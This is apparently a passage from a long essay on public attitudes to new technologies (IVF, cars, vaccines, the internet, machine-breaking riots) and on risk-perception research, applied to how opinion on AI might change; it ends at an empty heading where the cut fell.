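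Opinion on discarding spare embryos has barely changed, even as IVF has become routine. Doctors often fertilise several eggs and discard the embryos they don't use. In 1978, 45% of the women in the Harris poll would allow this and 40% would not. In 2024, 49% of adults told Gallup that destroying frozen embryos was morally acceptable and 43% said it was wrong. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough. The dispute still affects treatment. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law, and clinics there closed their IVF services until legislators protected them from prosecution. Opposition to some uses of IVF has grown. In Australia, strong disapproval of using it to choose a child's sex rose from 31% in 2007 to 40% in 2016, according to *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*.

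Early opponents also affected American research, though probably not as they intended. From 1975 the federal government could not fund IVF experiments without the approval of a national ethics board, and it did not set up the board until January 1978, as Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* reported. IVF in the United States then developed in private clinics. Weber concludes from Henig's book that a long debate with neither clear laws nor public money leaves society with less control, because private money comes with fewer ethical conditions. Britain's experience supports that reading, since Parliament allowed the work and created a licensing authority for it, while the American delay produced no comparable national system of rules.

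### The car in American cities

Nobody ran scientific national polls on the car in the 1920s, so historians have to judge opinion from newspapers, court cases and votes. *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, which Peter Norton adapted from his book *Fighting Traffic*, describes cities where people walked, talked and let their children play in the street, with the support of law and custom. When a car hit somebody, judges and juries usually blamed the driver. A New York traffic judge said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right to drive and that the state could withdraw the privilege entirely.

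When drivers who had killed a child pleaded that the accident was unavoidable, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* called this plea "the perjury of a murderer", according to the University of Virginia. In 1923 the same newspaper ran a cartoon that likened the car to Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, as Norton recounts in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

In Cincinnati this anger led to a vote. In the early 1920s a small committee proposed that every car in the city be fitted with a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* describes the campaign. Supporters spent $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from about 2,200 donors and had the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the doctors' association and the main labour council. They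 warned that the rule would build a wall around the city, and pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill in neutral at any speed. Voters rejected the proposal by 92,427 to 14,012.

Money alone probably doesn't explain a margin of more than six to one. Many people who hated reckless drivers may have thought the governor was a bad remedy or feared it would hurt the city's trade. Angry editorials may also have made opposition look more common than it was. Voters rejected the one strict limit on the ballot despite a furious press and sympathetic courts.

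Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs, which called themselves "motordom", still took such proposals seriously. Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that publicity about deaths could lead to almost unbearable restrictions, and wanted to persuade people that streets were for vehicles. In 1922 another insider, Edward Mehren, called for "a radical revision of our conception of what a city street is for", as Planetizen's *The 100-Year Road to Car Dependency in the US* recounts. If streets were for cars, a pedestrian hit in one could be at fault. Motoring groups promoted the word "jaywalker" to ridicule people who crossed where they liked. In 1924 the traffic expert Miller McClintock drafted an ordinance for Los Angeles that restricted pedestrians, and it became a model for other cities.

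By 1930 most people agreed, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were mainly for motor traffic, according to an article by Norton quoted by the University of Virginia (2006). The change happened within ten years, too quickly for a new generation to account for it. Norton attributes it to a deliberate campaign to alter laws, social norms and engineering standards, and denies that a democratic majority chose it. But he also lists the growing number of city motorists among the advantages motoring interests had. The number of registered cars in the United States nearly tripled during the 1920s, so many people who had seen cars only as a danger now owned one. Industry persuasion and the benefits of owning a car both contributed to the change, and the surviving evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

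People came to accept cars even as cars killed more people, partly because they had learned to blame the victims. Cincinnati recorded 103 motor deaths in the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. Deaths fell much later, after critics such as the lawyer Ralph Nader had pressed for safety standards, which Congress first required of car makers nationwide in 1966.

### Vaccination

The benefit of a vaccine is harder to see than a baby or a car, because it is an illness that does not happen. Before the United States licensed a measles vaccine in 1963, doctors reported hundreds of thousands of cases a year. By 2000 there were fewer than 1,000, according to *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States*. Parents who have never seen measles may think more about the vaccine's side effects than about the disease. Researchers call this complacency, and it implies that a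 technology can lose support because it has worked.

Smallpox vaccination of infants was compulsory in Scotland from 1863 until 1907, when a new law let parents refuse by signing a form before a magistrate or solicitor. Glasgow had been through two smallpox epidemics between 1900 and 1904, which killed nobody in some wards and as many as 69 people in others. Angelopoulos, Stewart and Mancy (2023), in *Local infectious disease experience influences vaccine refusal rates*, found that more parents refused the vaccine between 1907 and 1913 in wards where fewer people had caught or died of smallpox. In 1907, refusals ranged from none in some wards to more than 20% of births in others.

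The refusals came after the epidemics, so they cannot have caused them. Poverty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Smallpox was worst in the poorer eastern wards, where parents may also have found it harder to spare the time and money for the form. Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted for the social conditions the city recorded, which reduces this problem but does not quite remove it. Their result also fits what the city's medical officer saw during the first epidemic. People in tenements with an outbreak accepted a second vaccination, while those elsewhere in the infected districts showed "complete apathy".

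A safety scare can change attitudes much faster. In 1974 British doctors published a study of 36 children who had severe neurological problems after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Newspapers and television took up the families' stories. A national inquiry later judged the risk extremely low, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, but by then vaccination rates had collapsed, and large outbreaks of whooping cough followed. Vaccination rates in England and Wales recovered as parents and doctors regained confidence, and reached 92% in 1992, according to *Investigating the pertussis resurgence in England and Wales*. Recovering from a mostly mistaken fear took 18 years, but it shows that confidence can return once the disease is visible again and the evidence is reassuring.

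Vaccination became a party issue in the United States even though people had benefited from it for decades. The share of adults who told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 64% in 2001 to 54% in 2015, rose slightly to 58% in 2019, and then dropped to 40% in 2024. Complacency could explain much of the first fall, but not most of the last one, because almost all of that fall was among Republicans, and measles was about as rare for Democrats. NY1 (2024) reports that 52% of Republicans and people who lean Republican gave that answer in 2019 and 26% in 2024, though the parties had hardly differed in 2001. The bitter arguments over Covid-19 vaccines and mandates between 2019 and 2024 are a likelier cause.

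### The internet and social media

The internet began with far more goodwill than AI has. Jeffrey Cole, who has studied the internet's social effects since the 1990s, contrasts the fear of AI with the hope that greeted the internet in USC Annenberg's *AI has begun with fear*. He writes that the internet's promise proved real, but that it also brought more problems than anyone expected.

Americans' views of the internet industry improved for about fifteen years as use spread, then worsened. According to Gallup, the share with a positive view averaged 46% in 2001–2005 and 52% in 2006–2014, and reached 60% in 2015. By 2019 it had dropped to 43%, as Gallup and Knight Foundation's *Techlash* reports. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* reports a larger fall over the same four years. The share who thought technology companies had a positive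 effect on the country fell from 71% to 50%, and the share who thought the effect was negative rose from 17% to 33%. Positive views fell by similar amounts in both parties.

No single accident caused this. During this period, Russia used social media to interfere in the 2016 election, and in 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. People still used and benefited from the technology, and the complaints that Pew Research Center recorded were more about power than usefulness. In 2018, 55% of respondents said technology companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought social media sites probably censored political views they disliked.

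After 2019 the parties moved apart. Positive views among Republicans fell from 58% to 38% in two years, while Democrats became more positive (Van Green, 2021, *Republicans increasingly critical of several major U.S. institutions*). These figures don't continue the earlier series, in which only 44% of Republicans were positive in 2019. In that 2019 survey, 18% of all respondents volunteered a mixed or neutral answer or gave no opinion.

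People also judge the companies, the network and its uses separately. In February and March, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens from an opt-in panel about six technologies.

| Technology | Effect on society: positive / negative | Effect on own life: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 76% / 5% | 72% / 5% |
| The internet | 66% / 16% | 72% / 8% |
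| Smartphones | 61% / 21% | 65% / 13% |
| Television | 57% / 15% | 55% / 9% |
| AI | 29% / 44% | 30% / 26% |
| Social media | 26% / 53% | 35% / 30% |

The internet is still popular after thirty years of ordinary use, while social media is less popular than AI. More people think social media has helped them personally than harmed them, but a majority think it has harmed society. Most Americans use it anyway. So a technology can spread almost everywhere and stay in use without people coming to like it, and benefiting from it may do little to change their view of how it affects everyone else.

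Ratings of an industry can also recover. Positive ratings of the computer industry rose from a record low of 51% in 2021 to 59% in August 2025, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. A majority rated only three industries positively in 2025, and the internet industry was not one of them.

### What lists of foolish fears leave out

Articles about new technology often list things that once frightened people, to suggest that today's fears will look just as silly. The railway is usually on the list. *Demonized inventions* (Onusseit, 2023), an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says that some early critics thought trains were the work of the devil, and that Germans feared a "railway sickness" caused by speeds of up to 30 kilometres an hour. IVF also appears on such lists, as in The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, which compares it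 with gene editing.

Lists of past fears about technology mostly cover fears that turned out to be wrong, about technologies that people still use. They tend to omit technologies that governments restricted because people objected. In 1973, for example, the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land after years of complaints about sonic booms, which helped keep Concorde rare. The lists also make mature technologies look as if they had always been safe. The old fear of trains seems funny now partly because earlier passengers' complaints helped make trains safer. Early railways did kill people, and in 1889, after about 80 died in a collision near Armagh in Ireland, Parliament made automatic brakes and safer signalling compulsory on passenger lines.

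Lists of foolish panics also leave out sound warnings that were rejected at the time. In 1924 several workers who made a lead additive for petrol went mad and died, and New York, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. Federal experts then found no good reason to prohibit it, and motorists burned it for another half century before governments accepted that it was poisoning children. A list written in 1950 could have included the fear of leaded petrol as a foolish panic.

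A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 new technologies frighten people, and the fear is justified for 40 of them and groundless for 60. If societies abandon or fix 30 of the dangerous ones, 70 technologies survive unchanged. Anyone who looks back at only those 70 will find that the fear was groundless for 60 of them, or 86%. The figure for all 100 is 60%, but looking only at the survivors leaves out the 30 dangerous technologies that people abandoned or fixed because they were afraid.

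The selection can also hide the harm done by opposition. If people reject a useful technology because of a mistaken fear, nobody sees that it would have been harmless, so that mistake is also missing from the list. The whooping cough vaccine is a rare case where part of the harm is visible. Many countries replaced the original vaccine with one that has fewer side effects and that more parents accepted, but its protection fades sooner, according to *Evaluation of Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines*. Whooping cough has since returned in several of those countries.

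Historians who study these fears tend to judge them less harshly. Helmuth Trischler, the head of research at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, told Onusseit that fears often don't come true but make sense in their own time. The philosopher Christian Vater distinguished concern, which he thinks a democracy needs, from panic, which makes people run away. Neither view provides a way to tell in advance which fears are sound.

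### Does opposition fade with benefits?

People tend to become more accepting of a technology once they have lived with it, but the tendency is weak. IVF, the car, vaccination and the internet all survived, so they can't show how often opposition succeeds, and four cases are too few to give a rate. They are enough to show that acceptance doesn't always grow with familiarity. Germany's nuclear power stations are further evidence of this, since they began with high hopes and ended with a political decision to close them.

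People seem to accept a technology most reliably when anyone can see its benefits, when those benefits clearly come from the technology, and when the harm they feared doesn't appear. IVF met all of these conditions for infertile married couples. It did not persuade people who thought that destroying an embryo was wrong, because their objection did not depend on whether the baby was healthy. Vaccination brings enormous benefits, but they are hard to see because the diseases it prevents have become rare. People notice the benefits of social media every day, but they object to its effects on politics and on other people.

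AI's benefits will also vary in how visible they are. If an AI system helps a radiologist find a tumour early, the patient may never know it made a difference, much as a vaccinated child never knows about the measles they avoided. A chatbot's help is much easier for its user to see.

People may also lose the chance to influence a technology for reasons other than gratitude. American pedestrians lost their claim to the street in about ten years, while road deaths were still rising, because a well-organised industry changed the rules and many of their neighbours bought cars. Critics of social media found a large audience only after more than a decade of public enthusiasm, when billions of people were already using it.

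## What makes people accept or reject a new technology?

IVF and social media both spread widely and brought benefits, but only IVF became well liked. Since the 1970s psychologists have used surveys and experiments to find out why people judge technologies so differently. Most of this research concerns nuclear power, food and nanotechnology, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. The research gives several reasons to expect that benefits will reduce hostility to AI, and some to expect that they won't.

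### Dread and unfamiliarity

Experts usually measure a risk by how many people it is likely to kill each year. Most other people don't, as the American psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987), which drew on a decade of surveys. In one, his group asked college students, members of the League of Women Voters and professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second. Ordinary people estimated annual deaths fairly well when asked, but they didn't rank the risks in that order, so ignorance of the death tolls doesn't explain the difference.

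People also rated each hazard on qualities such as whether those exposed to it had chosen it and whether it could kill many people at once. Most of these qualities fell into two clusters. The first, which Slovic called "dread", covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who suffers them. The second, "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, while its unfamiliarity mattered less.

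AI would score very differently on these scales depending on which kind of AI a person has in mind. A chatbot that suggests recipes is familiar, and its user can close it at any time, while a system that might act against its makers' wishes is new, hard to understand and, in the worst case, catastrophic. Years of using the chatbot might do little to reduce dread of the more powerful system.

In 2016, Christine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated one of the original 1970s surveys with an American online sample and found broadly similar dimensions. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had raised a more serious objection in 2000, which was that Slovic's group averaged the ratings of each hazard across many people, removing most of the disagreement between them. Sjöberg found that the same qualities explained only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individuals thought a hazard was.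 Dread can explain why people worry more about nuclear power than about bicycles, but it explains much less of why some people worry about nuclear power more than others do.

Familiarity can reduce fear. Mad cow disease alarmed 85% of people where it was new and 40% where they had known it for years, according to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*. Countries that had known the disease longer had also had more time to make their beef safer, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference. Learning about a danger can also make it more frightening. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, compared surveys from just before and just after the 1986 reactor accident. After the accident, people felt they knew more about the risks of nuclear power, but they also dreaded it more. The sample was small, and people rated the risk as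 less severe after the accident, perhaps because some had imagined something worse.

Researchers disagree about whether the public misjudges risk. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a legal scholar's review of Slovic's work, concludes that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk. The risk consultant Peter Sandman (2001) argues that experts define risk too narrowly, and that the public is right to take some hazards more seriously than their death tolls suggest. Better information should help if Sunstein is right, but if Sandman is right, people will stay worried until somebody changes the technology or gives them more control over it. Experts can't measure the risk of future frontier AI systems by annual deaths, because those systems don't exist yet.

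### Who benefits and who chose the risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. Slovic's group later argued that much of this difference might have other causes. Imposed risks also tend to be more catastrophic and less fairly shared, and people may object to those qualities more than to the lack of choice.

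A technology can also be worth having for a country but not for some of its people. The National Academies' *Improving Risk Communication* notes that industries that pollute air and water also provide jobs and profits, and that measures to protect most people can put others in more danger. Similarly, people who live near data centres live with the noise and the demand for power and water, while most of the people who use the computers live elsewhere.

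Offering to pay the people who bear a technology's risks can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store there, and 51% said yes. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly payments, support fell to 25%. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had weakened people's sense of civic duty. Payment might work better in a town that already sees a data centre as a billionaire's project, because residents there feel less civic duty to accept it, but they could also see the money as a bribe.

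### The affect heuristic

People often like or dislike a technology before they have thought much about it, and then judge its risks and benefits to match. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. It leads people to think that the riskier something is, the less good it does, even though high risk probably tends to go with high benefit, because societies ban most things that are both dangerous and useless.

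*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested this explanation. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Half of them had about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between an item's perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 for these students and −0.12 for those who could take their time. People seem to rely more on a general feeling when they have little time to think.

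The second experiment was designed to change people's feelings about a technology. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read short texts that covered only risks or only benefits, and rated everything again. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power but not its benefits. Its readers' average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

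These averages hide a lot of inconsistency. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, so both ratings moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all attempts.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same general result, with one exception.

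| What people read | Rating the text did not address | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |

The theory predicts that people who learn a technology has few benefits will think it riskier, but participants didn't. This suggests that telling people AI is mostly hype would not make them more afraid of it. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither the original experiment nor theirs showed that feelings caused the changes in ratings. People may instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Participants gave their second ratings straight after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last a week.

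### Does knowledge bring approval?

Scientists have often assumed that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, an idea critics call the "deficit model". Allum, Sturgis and colleagues tested it in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), using the original data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries. Most of the surveys asked about people's attitudes and included true-or-false questions about science, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves.

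After allowing for age, sex and education, people who knew more were slightly more favourable. The average coefficient was 0.08, which means that someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge (better informed than about five people in six) would be only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. Knowledge on its own accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitude. For general knowledge, the coefficient was 0.14 with attitudes to science as a whole and close to zero with attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to genetically modified food better.

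The link between knowledge of science and approval of it is weak but widespread. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one of 144 countries, using a 2018 global survey. Neither study shows that knowledge causes approval, since people who already like science may learn more about it. Knowledge can also go with disapproval. Allum and colleagues cite British research in which people who knew more science were less favourable to research on human embryos. In another British study, well-informed people held strong views both for and against agricultural biotechnology.

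Few people had heard of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, so researchers could watch opinions about it form. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans for *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. About 80% knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Some respondents read a balanced account of the risks and benefits before answering, and others read nothing.

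People disagreed more after reading the balanced account. People with individualistic and hierarchical values, who dislike interference in markets and are comfortable with differences in rank, became more likely than similar people who had read nothing to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more likely to think the opposite. Kahan calls this tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values "cultural cognition". People find it easier to believe that an activity is harmful if they already disapprove of those who profit from it.

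Earlier polls found that people who were familiar with nanotechnology liked it, and some researchers expected support to grow as awareness spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the published account of the experiment, calls this expectation the "familiarity hypothesis". Kahan's team found instead that people whose values already inclined them towards technology were more likely to have learned about it. A poll showing that people who know about AI like it more could have the same explanation.

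*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments. In one, people read arguments from fictional experts and tended to agree with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. Opinions moved closer together when people saw experts with values like their own on both sides. In the other, the researchers varied which uses of nanotechnology they mentioned. People thought nanotechnology was riskier when the description stressed its use in removing arsenic from water or protecting against biological weapons. The researchers suspected that anxiety about arsenic or biological weapons had spread to nanotechnology.

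Surveys on other risks also suggest that values matter. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that Americans' reactions to risk depended more on their values than on their factual knowledge, regardless of party or education. In a survey that Slovic has presented, 64% of the least egalitarian quarter of respondents agreed that if their community might run short of electricity, it should build a nuclear plant, compared with 35% of the most egalitarian quarter.

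The psychologist Sander van der Linden objected in 2016 that cultural cognition is more an account of why political opponents disagree about a few contested issues than a theory of culture. Opinion on AI partly supports this objection. Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, though they should have been more enthusiastic from the start if individualistic values made people favour technology. The pattern later reversed, and party loyalty explains that change better than lasting values do.

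### Trust and bad news

Most people can't check whether a reactor or an AI system is safe, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who run it. In a 1993 article, Slovic argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 students how a series of imagined news reports would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news that had a large effect was that a board of local residents and environmentalists would have legal power to shut the plant down.

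Bad news tends to affect people more than good news, but Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that this imbalance depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous people already thought the technology was. A year earlier, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon had tested for it among 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect overall, but people with firm opinions mostly interpreted events to suit them, so supporters gave more weight to good news and opponents to bad news. People in the middle also gave more weight to bad news.

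This could matter for AI because so many Americans told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. Firm opponents may discount an AI company's good news and its supporters may excuse its accidents, but the people in between are open to both and will probably react more strongly to the accidents. The one piece of good news that raised trust in Slovic's study also suggests that companies would gain more trust by giving outsiders power over them than by publishing reassuring test results.

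### How society magnifies a risk

In 1987, a radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia killed four people within weeks. More than 100,000 people queued for checks, which found about 250 to be contaminated. Buyers elsewhere in Brazil refused goods from the region, and the fear did far more economic damage than the radiation.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why risks that experts consider minor can have large effects. They argued that journalists, officials, campaigners and ordinary people change news of a danger as they pass it on, by choosing what to stress and how to interpret it. People then act on the altered version, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and their actions become news too. The same process can make a serious danger seem small, as happened for decades with leaded petrol.

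Renn and his colleagues tested the theory in 1992 on 128 hazardous events in the United States. The number of people exposed to a danger affected public perceptions more than the number injured or killed. This is a reason to expect strong reactions to AI incidents that hurt nobody, such as a leak of private conversations from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner criticised the theory as soon as it appeared for borrowing its main metaphor from electronics. An amplifier starts with a true signal, but people often disagree about how large a risk is. With AI the disagreement is extreme. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone will say that the media play the danger down, and someone who thinks this impossible will say that they exaggerate it. Researchers can use the theory to trace how claims about the danger spread, but not to settle which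 of these people is right.

### What should happen when AI's benefits appear

If the affect heuristic works as Finucane and colleagues thought, learning about a benefit of a technology should make people less afraid of its unrelated risks. For example, news that AI had helped to find a cancer drug would make people slightly less worried about AI hacking into computers. Each piece of news would probably have a small effect, but these effects might add up.

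Slovic's work on dread suggests that some discoveries could make people more afraid of AI. A system that designs a new protein or proves a famous theorem has done something useful, but it has also shown that it can do what very few humans can, which may alarm anyone who already fears losing control of AI. The nanotechnology results suggest a similar danger in promoting AI as a defence against pandemics or cyberattacks, because doing so reminds people of the threat. Experiments on how people react to AI discoveries are the best way to find out whether the usefulness or the alarm affects them more.

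Benefits will probably soften opinion most among people who receive them directly, chose to use the technology and bear little of the risk. A new medicine developed with AI will probably do much less to win over a translator who has lost work to AI. Some people in the Ipsos survey called AI bad for society but good for them personally. The affect heuristic, in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by their overall feeling about it, does not easily explain this split.

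The research on knowledge predicts that people will warm very slightly to AI as they learn more about it, while cultural cognition predicts that they will divide. Neither prediction fits Pew's figures well, because the parties swapped positions while the national total barely changed. That looks more like people taking cues from political leaders than learning about AI. If so, the effect of a medical breakthrough on opinion could depend on who claims credit for it. A president who presented it as a victory over the other party might win over some supporters and put off as many opponents.

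Harms also make the news more easily than unnoticed benefits, such as a tumour found early with AI's help. When someone dies after bad advice from a chatbot, journalists can report on a named victim and a grieving family, and a lawsuit may keep the story in the papers for years. Public hostility could therefore grow even while AI was preventing many more deaths than it caused.

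## Did workers who broke machines slow industrialisation?

A translator who has lost work to AI has a more direct reason to oppose it than someone who only finds it alarming. Many English textile and farm workers were in a similar position two centuries ago, and some broke the machines that threatened their jobs, but they did not stop industrialisation. The Luddites, textile workers active from 1811 to 1816, did not keep the machines out for long. The farm labourers who rioted in 1830–32 probably delayed the use of machines where they rioted, though nobody knows by how much.

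### What the Luddites wanted

On 11 March 1811 armed workers attacked a stocking factory at Arnold, near Nottingham, and destroyed its knitting frames. They claimed to take orders from a "General Ludd", according to EBSCO, but he did not exist. Over the following months the attacks spread to the woollen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester.

The Nottinghamshire knitters objected to how some employers used the knitting frame, not to the frame itself, which was more than two centuries old and provided their living. These employers used wide frames to make sheets of fabric, then cut these up and sewed them into cheap stockings. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, also lists wage cuts and the hiring of men who had not served an apprenticeship among the knitters' grievances. In Yorkshire, shearing frames and gig mills were replacing the croppers altogether,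 as History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* explains. The croppers were skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. A knitter might have settled for better pay and an end to shoddy stockings, but a cropper had little to gain from any agreement that let the new machines stay.

Breaking machines was also a way to bargain. Strikes were hard to organise because the workshops were scattered, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", as quoted in an account from Murray State University. The Luddites also petitioned and wrote letters, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. A witness statement in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes men breaking ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine at Linthwaite in Yorkshire, and threatening to blow up the premises if they came back and found any machinery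 there.

Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary on AI, describes the Luddites as concerned with who controlled technology and how it affected people. This description fits the knitters better than the croppers, who would have lost their trade no matter who owned the shearing frames.

*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the number of active Luddites only in the low thousands, at a time when up to a million people worked in textiles. It describes them as mainly an elite of skilled workers who had served seven-year apprenticeships and thought they were owed a living.

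The government responded as if it faced an uprising. Britain was at war with Napoleon and much of its army was abroad, so ministers saw the attacks as evidence of disloyalty, according to The Victorian Web. They sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, which the economists Frey and Rahbari note in *Automation and its enemies* was more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. Machine-breaking had been a crime since 1721, and the Frame Breaking Act of 1812 made it punishable by death, according to History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*. The poet Lord Byron told the House of Lords that only absolute want could have driven the men to it, but the act passed easily. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

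The croppers' own figures show that their attacks did little to slow the spread of machines. In an 1817 petition to Parliament, they reported that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire had grown from 5 to 72 since 1806, and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only some. The attacks may have made individual mill owners wait, but a lasting delay is unlikely, given that the number of mechanical shears rose nearly fifteenfold in eleven years.

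### The Swing riots

Far more people depended on threshing (beating grain out of its husks). English farm labourers threshed by hand through the winter and earned up to half of their income in those months from it. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

In August 1830, after a wet spring and summer, labourers in Kent began to riot. The unrest spread to 45 counties. Rioters burned farm buildings, sent landlords threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", and attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19.

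Some historians have doubted that machines were a major cause of the riots, which also followed a poor harvest, a revolution in France, and years of resentment over poor relief and Irish immigrants' effect on wages. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that accounts of both the Luddites and the Swing riots had greatly exaggerated workers' fear of replacement.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used data on 9,674 parishes to test whether riots were more common where there were threshing machines. No census of the machines exists, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, usually because a farm with a machine was for sale or to let. They added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

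Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether the machines caused the riots, because parishes with machines might have been more prone to riots for some other reason, and farmers who expected trouble might not have bought a machine. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers grew more wheat on light soil than on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type was unrelated to population density, spending on the poor, the share of people working in farming, or the number of riots before 1830. If light-soil parishes had more machines and then more riots, but were otherwise much the same, the machines are the most likely cause.

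By this method, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots. A simpler comparison that adjusted for differences between parishes but didn't use soil gave an estimate below 0.4. Much of the gap probably comes from machines that the newspapers never mentioned. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. The larger estimate can't hold for every machine, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then have caused about 3,800 riots, and the data include only about 3,000. The study is good evidence that machines caused unrest, but not of how much each one caused.

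The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, the shared land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. These are correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive. They imply that a backlash against AI will depend partly on whether people who lose one kind of office work can find another, which will be harder if AI takes over many kinds at once.

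### After the riots

*Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), a plain-language summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that farmers in places where riots had occurred later avoided installing new machinery of any kind. Patenting also suffered near the riots. After 1830, parishes further away had higher rates of patenting, a pattern that did not exist before.

This is the most direct evidence that breaking machines slowed their spread, but it is thin. Caprettini and Voth's summary gives no figure for the size of either effect, and their 2020 article leaves both out of its main text. Farmers in those parishes may also have bought fewer machines because labour there was cheap. But Hobsbawm and George Rudé had reached a similar view from the historical record in *Captain Swing* (1969), where they judged the farm labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the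 century. The delay had ended by the later nineteenth century, when machines threshed most English grain.

Research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck suggests that the riots also helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, because fear of further unrest helped reformers win the election of 1831. The Act gave more men the vote, but not farm labourers. In 1834 the reformed Parliament replaced the old system of poor relief with a harsher one based on workhouses.

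### Engels' pause

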